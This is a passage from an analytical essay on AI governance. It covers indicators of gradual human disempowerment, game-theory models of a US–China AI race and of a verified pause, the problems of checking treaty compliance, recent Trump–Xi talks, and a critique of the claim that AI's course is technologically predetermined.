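If wages fell as a share of the economy, how governments then treated people would be better evidence than the fall itself. The fall would not settle the disagreement, because people could earn a smaller share and keep their political influence. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of American federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. If that figure fell sharply and governments maintained benefits and rights, the comparison with pensioners would look sound.

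| What to watch | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence for the replies |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs to AI | Politicians cut their benefits as their taxes fall | Parties compete for their votes |
| Police and armed forces | Fewer people have to agree before a domestic operation | People keep the posts where refusal matters, or outsiders verify that AI refuses unlawful orders |
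| Court rulings against automated decisions | Agencies delay or ignore them | Agencies change or withdraw the system |
| Government work done by AI | Nobody left in the agency could take it back | Trained staff could resume it |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. Both are worth tracking, but they measure how much people have delegated, and delegation can be harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way to regain their influence. The last row of the table is therefore especially important.

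Some of the signs would appear too late to be useful. Once politicians had stopped responding to voters, for example, voters would find it hard to make them start again. But a government can test now whether an agency can take back its work from an AI system, by switching the system off for a week and seeing whether the staff can still pay pensions.

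## Competition between states and the difficulty of keeping agreements

A government that wants to slow AI down to protect its citizens may still hesitate because a rival might not slow down. No world government exists to enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each will keep it only while that seems better than breaking it. The same commitment problem lets a government set aside limits at home, though people under secret surveillance cannot retaliate as a rival state can.

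### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing. The numbers below measure how much each country values each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each country would still gain by breaking its own promise. The result does not require either government to be foolish or hostile.

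Real countries deal with each other for years, so a country that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose two countries play this game once a year, and each shows restraint until the other races, then races every year after that. A country that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, and 2 instead of 3 in every later year. The weight of those later losses depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year. By cheating, the country gains 1 now and loses δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The loss is at least as large as the gain if δ is 0.5 or more, so a government need not be very patient to keep the agreement.

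This assumes that the other country notices the breach within the year. If noticing takes three years, the cheating country gains the extra 1 three times before the punishment starts. Restraint is then worthwhile only if δ³ is at least 0.5, or δ at least about 0.79. Slow detection can therefore make an agreement fail even when both sides want it.

The belief that the race will soon be over can also make agreements hard to keep. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that one country wins outright, after which nobody can reward or punish anybody. A government that would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.9 should then use 0.45, which is too low for the threat of future punishment to sustain cooperation. Governments that expect AI to settle the race within a few years are the least likely to be restrained by such threats.

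### When trust is enough

Racing alone is less attractive if it could ruin the country that does it. Suppose its payoff of 4 comes with a 37.5% chance of a disaster that leaves the country with nothing. The average payoff is then 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. A country still does better by racing if its rival races, but it now does better by holding back if its rival holds back.

This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare instead. With the numbers above, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

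The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster for a state that races alone passes 25%. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so if Beijing puts that chance at 30% and Washington puts it at 5%, only Beijing would respond to reassurance. Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2024 that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma (a stag hunt), while a 2025 model by Abraham and colleagues produces either game, depending on the assumptions.

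### How rivalry reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety level wins.

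Suppose one of two teams leads the other by 0.2 in skill. Their enmity, *e*, is 0 if each team would be just as happy for its rival to win safely as to do so itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's victory no better than a disaster. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2, which gives it about a *s* − 0.2 chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than 0.2/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead.

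When enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. When enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and when enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe. Better relations between rivals can therefore reduce the danger even if neither agrees to slow down.

Extra teams can make the race more dangerous. Information about the teams' skill can too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut more corners on safety than one that can only guess.

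*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a later model by Tan (2025) in which even a terrible shared danger does not slow the race. Suppose a safe AI would be worth 50, with 80% going to whoever builds it first and 20% to the follower. Building it costs the leader 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100. The leader's expected payoff is 20 − 50 − 10 = −40, and the follower's is 5 − 50 = −45. Both would be better off if nobody built it, but each would rather lead than follow.

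A country faces the same expected loss of 50 from a disaster whether it leads or follows, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two, and a worse disaster wouldn't either. Unlike in the stag hunt, each country here assumes its rival will build the AI anyway. The danger gives each country a good reason to want an agreement but no reason to stop alone.

### Comparing AI with arms control

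In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ali Dasdan extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players and lists five conditions for a "structural tragedy."

1. Several independent actors make their own decisions.
2. Each can hold back or push ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others.
3. Pushing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if all pushed ahead.
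5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

Dasdan proves that if each party always does better by pushing ahead, but all would be better off if everyone held back, the only stable outcome of a game played once is that everyone pushes ahead. The proof does not rely on agreements being hard to enforce. That difficulty is relevant to whether the bad outcome lasts, which Dasdan treats as a hypothesis. Dasdan argues that AI development plausibly meets the proof's conditions but does not prove it, and accepts that the real problem may be one of trust, as in the stag hunt, where each party would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same.

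The paper then compares AI with weapons that states have had some success in controlling. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Military and economic motives | Mainly military | Mainly military | Both, pushing the same way |
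| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to a limited extent | Possible to a limited extent | Not possible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, no system for biological ones | Inspectors can observe materials | Software hard to observe, large computing sites partly observable |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed | Low, since leading brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
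| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
| Time available to agree on rules | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less |

AI looks harder to control on most rows, but the first three all reflect its usefulness to businesses as well as armies, so counting rows gives that fact too much weight. Verification deserves more than one-eighth of the weight. An agreement on frontier AI would mostly concern very large training runs, which need the computing sites that outsiders can partly observe.

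Dasdan also calculates an index for each problem by grading the five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000) and taking the fifth root of the product. AI gets two highs and three extremes, for an index of 3,981. Nuclear rivalry, climate change and bank runs each have an index of 1,000.

These numbers look more precise than they are. Dasdan assigned every grade by hand and describes the index as heuristic. Nuclear rivalry has a low grade for the number of actors, while AI has a high one because Dasdan counts everyone who develops or deploys AI. If AI had the same low grade, and its enforcement problem were high instead of extreme, it would score 1,000, the same as nuclear rivalry. The index goes up when cooperation would prevent more harm, although Dasdan's analysis of repeated games finds that a larger benefit makes cooperation easier to sustain.

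### A pause that becomes harder to keep

Growing computing power can make cheating more tempting over time, which the simple repeated game leaves out because every year in it is the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows this with a model of a pause between two powers, one of which is six months behind the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research, and each watches for secret progress by the other.

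The pause depends on the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the rival's gain becomes decisive. At the start, a follower that is six months behind the halted leader needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats. Catching up takes longer than the lag because 81% of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

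During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after one year therefore needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. The leader's AI is still as far ahead, but the leader has less time to react.

Gan next works out how much monitoring the countries need and how much they would pay for. In the example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If monitors catch a country cheating in time, the other restarts its programme and both end up in the open race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth about 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as complying.

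The shorter the window, the more intensively monitors have to work to reach 32%. Each country gains 1.5 more from a pause than from a race, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below that in month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which countries can sustain the pause |
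|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot start |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The limit of 31.8 months comes instead from the planned length of the pause, which is 36 months. After the limit, a country that started cheating would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. Agreement is hardest between near-equals, because a follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would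 make an agreement between them possible, at least at first.

These dates all follow from a scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the pace of progress, the six-month lag and the level of danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and acknowledges having no evidence for how much the two governments value survival and control. The finding that the window shrinks as computing power grows is more robust, since it held in every variation Gan tried that had a window to begin with.

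The agreement can be hard to keep when the danger is either very high or very low. The example uses milder risks than the scenario it is based on. Under the scenario's own risks, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather stay paused than restart, and knowing this, the rival would not be deterred. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to restart to be credible, and the countries can then sustain the pause until month 10.4, but they would somehow have to get through the first six months without that threat. If full-speed development instead has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the pause is worth so little to the countries that they would pay for enough monitoring to sustain it for only about three days.

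Deterrence in this model is also weaker than the word suggests, because a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of not being caught. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A defence ministry that wanted to be confident of catching a cheat would probably find the agreement inadequate, even though a rival that weighed its gains and losses would have no reason to break it.

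The window shrinks because computing power grows, so a treaty that also limited new chips would make it shrink more slowly. That treaty would cost much more, because the same chips serve paying customers.

### What inspectors could check

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, describes what verification might involve. The United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train new models only in audited clusters. The pause would last five years, much longer than any version of Gan's example allows.

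Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check, because they are large and need a lot of electricity. But Dasdan notes that electricity use is an ambiguous clue, since ordinary cloud services and cryptocurrency mining use a lot of it too. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a secret programme needs, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites every year.

A government may also refuse inspections because of what inspectors could learn. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks such access is politically unacceptable to both powers, which have begun to guard their leading models closely. Leicht also thinks researchers have made verification more technically feasible without making suspicious governments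 more willing to allow it.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman similarly argued that the openness needed to prove compliance with an arms agreement can also expose a country's weaknesses. Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources that countries spend, not this loss of secrecy. If governments valued the secrecy as highly as the resources, the effect would be much like doubling the monitoring cost, which rules out the pause from the start.

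The problem is less severe if inspectors can confirm that a country is complying without learning how advanced its AI is. Counting the chips in a data centre reveals less than reading the weights of the model they are training. A treaty based on chip counts would miss some violations, but governments would be more likely to sign it.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Chatham House concludes that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, citing the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the stricter bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It expects a serious AI failure to similarly weaken vetoes and speed up decisions, but warns that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

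Leicht puts more weight on interests. Governments will sign even a cleverly designed treaty only when their own calculations change. Leicht's example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. A disaster can change a government's interests, but so can the cost of racing or the fear that a third country will obtain the technology. Leicht therefore expects several narrow agreements at different times, whereas Chatham House emphasises a single shock.

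Another reason Leicht doubts early treaties is that governments keep changing their minds about how important AI is, and each change can undo compromises that diplomats have already reached. If a negotiation begins with deepfakes and later turns to military power, it will probably have to start again with more senior people.

According to both accounts, the United States has little to gain from an international agreement because it can regulate its own companies. This reasoning holds for harm from American models, but American law cannot slow a Chinese developer. A US government that feared losing a race to China, or an accident in a Chinese laboratory, would therefore have something to gain from an agreement.

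Waiting for a crisis also leaves too little time to train inspectors or agree on how to count chips, even if governments can sign a statement overnight. Leicht recommends preparing short, separable proposals in advance, which tired leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. Tested inspection methods would be at least as useful, since in Gan's model the cost of monitoring determines whether a pause can begin.

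### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two largest powers have held talks since Chatham House described global discussions as being at a standstill. Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington in late September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government refers to AI.

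Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

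Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But their public positions still differed widely. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

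None of the announced measures limits how capable either country's AI may become. The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it depends on a government reporting its own failures, much as Australia depended on OpenAI's email. It would not reveal a secret training programme. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, regular contact could still build enough trust for both to restrain themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need verification and a credible response to cheating.

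The promise about military decisions would be particularly hard to check. Dasdan cites an account of the war in Ukraine in which about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming and limited range. Both armies therefore have a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a human operator. A drone with this ability looks the same as one without it, so an inspector would have to examine software that no army wants to share.

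The United States also tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who see the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists chips among the main unresolved disputes.

In Gan's model, export controls have two opposite effects on a future pause. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which gives the leader longer to respond to cheating. But a stronger leader can expect to do better in an open race, so the follower gains less from restraint. If the leader's expected share of control rises from 50% to 55%, the pause ends at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. If controls also increased hostility, the model of Armstrong,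 Bostrom and Shulman implies that rivals would take greater risks.

### Few players and a shared danger

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large common stake. Gan points out that a pause between the two leading AI powers would have both advantages. Two countries have only each other to watch, whereas ten would form 45 pairs, any of which could quarrel. Kapelko similarly argues that when only a few AI companies are at the frontier, they can see who broke an agreement, and they expect to deal with one another again.

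The size of the shared danger matters in the repeated game too. If mutual racing is worth 1 to each country instead of 2, because it is more dangerous, a cheat loses 2 every year after being discovered. The discount factor needed to sustain the agreement then falls from one half to one third. If cheating goes undetected for three years, the threshold falls from 0.79 to about 0.69. A greater shared danger can therefore partly make up for weak verification.

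This is a serious reply to the claim that states cannot cooperate on AI. It depends on both governments believing in the danger and expecting to deal with each other for years, and neither condition is certain. A leader who thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will control it safely has no reason to see a race as a loss for both sides. Gan's results also show that very great danger can weaken an agreement if it makes the threat to restart the race less than credible.

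Other countries may join the competition. Chatham House considers the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, but a pause would give other countries time to catch up, and they could use anything the leaders published or failed to protect. Better security for model weights and training methods would slow them. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which a follower learns from the leader lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The US and Chinese governments could each improve security at their own laboratories without waiting for a treaty.

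## The argument that technology fixes the outcome in advance

Rivalry makes restraint difficult, but two governments that could verify an agreement could still choose it. Technological determinists argue that technology largely fixes how society develops. If they are right, faster parliaments, better-informed regulators and verifiable treaties might delay the outcome but could do little to change it.

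Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation", so AI agents able to do entire jobs will come whatever anyone decides. The three founded Mechanize, which works to automate labour, and the essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Their business benefits if talented people believe the argument, which is a reason to check it closely but not evidence that it is false.

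### Four claims about inevitability

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that somebody will invent it, that it will arrive at a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that certain people will benefit. Evidence for one of these claims often isn't evidence for the others.

| Claim | Applied to AI that can do whole jobs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Somebody will eventually build it | Generations pass in which people could build it and nobody does |
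| Timing | It will arrive about when computing power makes it affordable | A law or an investment decision moves the date by years |
| Form | Agents that replace workers will beat tools that assist them | Tools that assist workers stay competitive |
| Distribution | The same people will gain whatever governments do | Countries with the same technology share its gains differently |

A determinist who shows that institutions cannot prevent an invention has not yet shown that they cannot constrain AI. A government that could not prevent an invention could still constrain the people who built it by delaying it ten years, requiring a safer design or taxing the profits.

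### The evidence for predetermination

Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the method the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues conclude that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

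Societies with no contact with one another also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met people whose ancestors had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Like the Spanish, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, cities with rectangular street grids, a hereditary nobility, officials who collected taxes and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies discover technologies more than they design them.

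Barnett and colleagues expect any attempt to prevent a technology to fail if the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they think AI will offer larger ones than anything before it. In their account, governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price, but could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which have no substitute.

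They apply the same reasoning to the form AI will take. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that the use of tools that assist people can never grow faster than the supply of people to use them, and that companies that replace their workers will eventually outcompete those that only equip them.

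### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more cautious thesis in 2009. According to his technological completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that people cannot build every possible design. A machine with 100 parts, each of which could be any of ten types, has 10^100 possible designs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. As Sandberg acknowledges, this is a weak objection because the conjecture concerns broad capabilities such as flight, and many different machines can fly.

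The conjecture also gives no date, which matters more. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s. Victorian workshops could probably have made the parts precisely enough, but nobody built even most of one of his larger engines until 1991. An invention can therefore be possible for well over a century before anyone completes it. The conjecture could be true even if AI capable of every human job arrived in 2500, so it supports the claim about invention but not the claims about timing, form or distribution.

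Sandberg also draws a different practical lesson from the conjecture than Barnett and colleagues do. Because some possible technologies might destroy civilisation, Sandberg sees the conjecture as a reason for people to coordinate to stop it from coming true. If they cannot, they can still try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones. The order matters because two worlds with the same inventions could have very different histories if only one developed a vaccine before the virus.

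### Competition as the mechanism

Simultaneous invention and the completion conjecture don't explain why a society would have to use a technology it dislikes. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians and sociologists had come to use "determinism" mainly as an insult, because when they studied particular inventions they found people arguing, changing their minds and making choices. Dafoe accepts those findings but thinks other patterns appear only at a larger scale. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the historians to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones, and who dismiss a colleague for noticing that the sea rises and falls with the Moon.

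Dafoe argues that military and economic competition pushes societies towards particular outcomes. Any group may decline to use a new technology, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, its neighbours have to do the same or risk losing their resources to that group. Japan's rulers, for example, gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853. People can still choose under this theory, but competition keeps some of their choices from lasting.

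*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, which could become a main source of economic competitiveness by automating labour and could help one state dominate its rivals militarily.

The historical evidence supports Dafoe's mechanism but also shows that the pressure to adopt technology varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad examined how states adopted technologies over two centuries. They found that countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and that governments promoted adoption partly because they feared attack or coercion. Dafoe likewise says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. If competition drives adoption, anything that makes states feel safer should give them more freedom to refuse a technology.

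Some rules also put a country at a much greater competitive disadvantage than others. Suppose two countries would both grow by 3% a year, but one adopts AI safety rules that reduce its growth to 2.9%. After 50 years, its economy is about 5% smaller than its rival's, which is unlikely to decide a war. If that country instead bans AI, and AI raises its rival's growth to 23%, it has only about one sixth of its rival's output after ten years. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a strong argument against one country banning AI alone, but a weak one against safety rules that barely slow growth. Barnett and colleagues discuss bans, but most institutions that constrain companies today do so without banning anything.

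### The forms that states take

In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes and co-authors extend this reasoning from the technologies states adopt to how states are organised internally. A state whose institutions make poor use of the available technology falls behind, and its leaders have to reform, copy a rival or risk defeat. When technology changes, a different kind of state may gain the advantage.

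Industrial economies needed educated workers, and their armies needed millions of recruits, so governments had practical reasons to build schools and extend rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will remove such reasons. A state that still spent heavily on its citizens might also lose ground to a competing state that spent the money on data centres. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel argues that democracy depends on an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

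Earlier research gives this theory some support. In late medieval Europe, sovereign territorial states competed with rivals such as city-states and leagues of trading towns. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that territorial states gained an advantage partly by rationalising their economies, through measures such as standardising weights and measures, and that this went along with a greater capacity to wage war.

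But competition does not always favour the same form. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition produces larger, more decentralised empires in low-density systems of states, and larger, more centralised states in high-density ones. Knowing that states will compete is therefore not enough to predict what AI will do to democracy. It would also matter, for example, whether free societies remained better at correcting their own mistakes, since that would still be useful in a country where machines did most of the work.

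Competition between states could even produce stronger institutions. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) starts from the same lack of any authority above states but predicts a world government. He argues that rivalry makes military technology more destructive, which makes living without a common authority steadily less tolerable. That prediction is at least as speculative as Mechanize's. But the two determinist arguments both start from rivalry between states and reach very different conclusions, so rivalry alone does not show that institutions must be weak.

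### Would somebody else build it?

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never lived, people would probably still have had telephones in the 1870s. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or wait for others to start it. That conclusion is reasonable when one small company applies it to its own choices.

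Unlike a single inventor, a government can affect many inventors at once. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of making a discovery in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If one laboratory gives up, the chance falls only to 87%. If a law stops eight of them, the chance falls to 36%, and the average wait for the discovery rises from about 13 months to almost three years.

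Hall and Héroult did not know of each other's work, and no government was trying to stop either of them. Cases like theirs show what happens when nobody intervenes, but not how an industry would respond to a law that covered most of it, particularly an industry in which a few companies in two countries do the most advanced work.

Even an unavoidable discovery can go unused for a long time. Drago notes in *Technocalvinism* that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them to move goods. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, which would support the view that inventions spread only when conditions are right. Drago replies that people can push carts themselves. Either way, knowing how to make wheels was not enough for people to start using them for transport.

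### Why a temporary delay can matter

Dafoe makes the best case that the timing of AI was largely fixed. Researchers understood the basic methods of training neural networks long before computers were fast enough to make them useful, so the breakthrough could not have come much earlier. It was also unlikely to come much later, because once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody would soon have noticed how well the methods worked.

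That explains the timing of an idea better than the timing of a frontier model, which costs far more to train than a doctoral student could afford. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, while investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Over ten years, cheaper hardware alone would multiply computing power by about 58, and the extra spending would multiply it by roughly another 9,500. Most of the growth has therefore come from decisions to spend money, and investors consider what the law will let them sell when they make those decisions.

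Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They oppose delaying AI because they think full automation would be good, bringing medical cures and great abundance. But that is an argument about what people should want, so a voter could reject it while accepting all of the essay's claims about invention.

In their essay, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor, however many barriers people build. Keller, who claims to be more of a technological determinist than most people, replies in *Water Above the Ocean* that a lot of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Two societies can also reach the same outcome in very different ways. Britain was probably bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while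 hundreds of thousands of people died when India was partitioned.

A delay can have permanent effects if people use it to do something that is hard to reverse. For example, voters who still have bargaining power could secure a constitutional right to a share of AI profits and keep it after their bargaining power declined. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on similar reasoning. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s even with the plan's slowdown. The plan would allow most of the automation that Mechanize predicts, but it is meant to gain time to spread the technology's power widely and keep the transition reversible.

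Slowing down also has drawbacks. Keller expects self-driving cars to save millions of lives and blames anyone who obstructs them for the deaths that follow. But a government can delay some kinds of AI without delaying others. Keller wants life-saving technology to spread faster and also wants laws against critical risks such as engineered plagues. Nothing about technology prevents a legislature from pursuing both.

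### Replacing workers or assisting them

Drago thinks Barnett and colleagues undermine their own argument about form by allowing for substitutes. If people can restrict a technology once they have a good alternative, they can gain control over it by developing that alternative. Governments and investors did this with solar and wind power, which they supported for decades before either could compete with coal. Drago wants the same for AI that assists people, such as a model that is trained on one person's knowledge and works only for that person. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing this technology, so both sides of this dispute have commercial interests.

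In 2025, Drago could fairly say that tools for assisting workers were more useful than clumsy autonomous agents. That advantage has shrunk quickly. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI projects that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding, confirming and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Assistive tools may remain better for tasks that depend on personal trust or local knowledge, but Drago has not shown that they will stay competitive in most jobs.

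Steering is also harder than the example of solar power suggests. Dafoe explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that to choose the better of two technologies, somebody has to see that both are feasible before the market does, and then predict the effects of each. Companies would pay a lot to know early what is feasible, and people have a poor record of predicting a technology's effects. Dafoe still considers steering very important because it is the reason for funding AI safety research. His example is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car.

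A government can influence the form of AI without foreseeing a whole technological future. It can require that a person be able to stop an agent, or make companies liable for what their agents do, and leave engineers to find the cheapest way to comply. Agents that people cannot stop might then be unprofitable, even if they were slightly more productive.

### The cloning exception

Countries have banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample but say it tells us little, because cloning has been possible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage.

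Drago objects that this makes the thesis impossible to refute. If people develop a technology, it counts as inevitable, and if they do not, either it offered no decisive advantage or not enough time has passed. He also complains that the essay begins with a claim about technologies in general and retreats to one about those with overwhelming advantages.

The explanation for cloning is reasonable by itself. A cloned child takes about 20 years to grow up, and Sandberg independently attributes the success of the ban to very low demand. A theory may also have limits, as long as its supporters set them before looking at the results. Researchers could test the theory by asking experts who did not know the outcomes to rate the military and economic advantages of many past technologies, using only what people knew at the time. If restrictions failed as often on the low-rated technologies as on the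 high-rated ones, or held for long periods on several of the high-rated ones, Barnett and colleagues would be wrong. Their essay offers a handful of examples they chose themselves, which is much weaker evidence.

They would also need to say how long a restriction must last to count as a success. A 60-year ban fails by the standard of the completion conjecture, but it would cover most of the lives of the people who voted for it.

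### Who would benefit

The essay's argument is weakest on distribution. Sweden and the United States use much the same technology but tax and share income very differently, so technology alone cannot have determined how they do so.

Barnett does not assume that automation will benefit workers. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize responded in a later post that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale, so most people would still live well.

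That answer depends on governments continuing to tax the richest companies in history to benefit people whose work nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments would have less reason to do this. Keller shares that fear and worries about AI because of determinism. If Keller is right about the incentives, the laws that govern redistribution become more important as automation advances.

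### When people believe in inevitability

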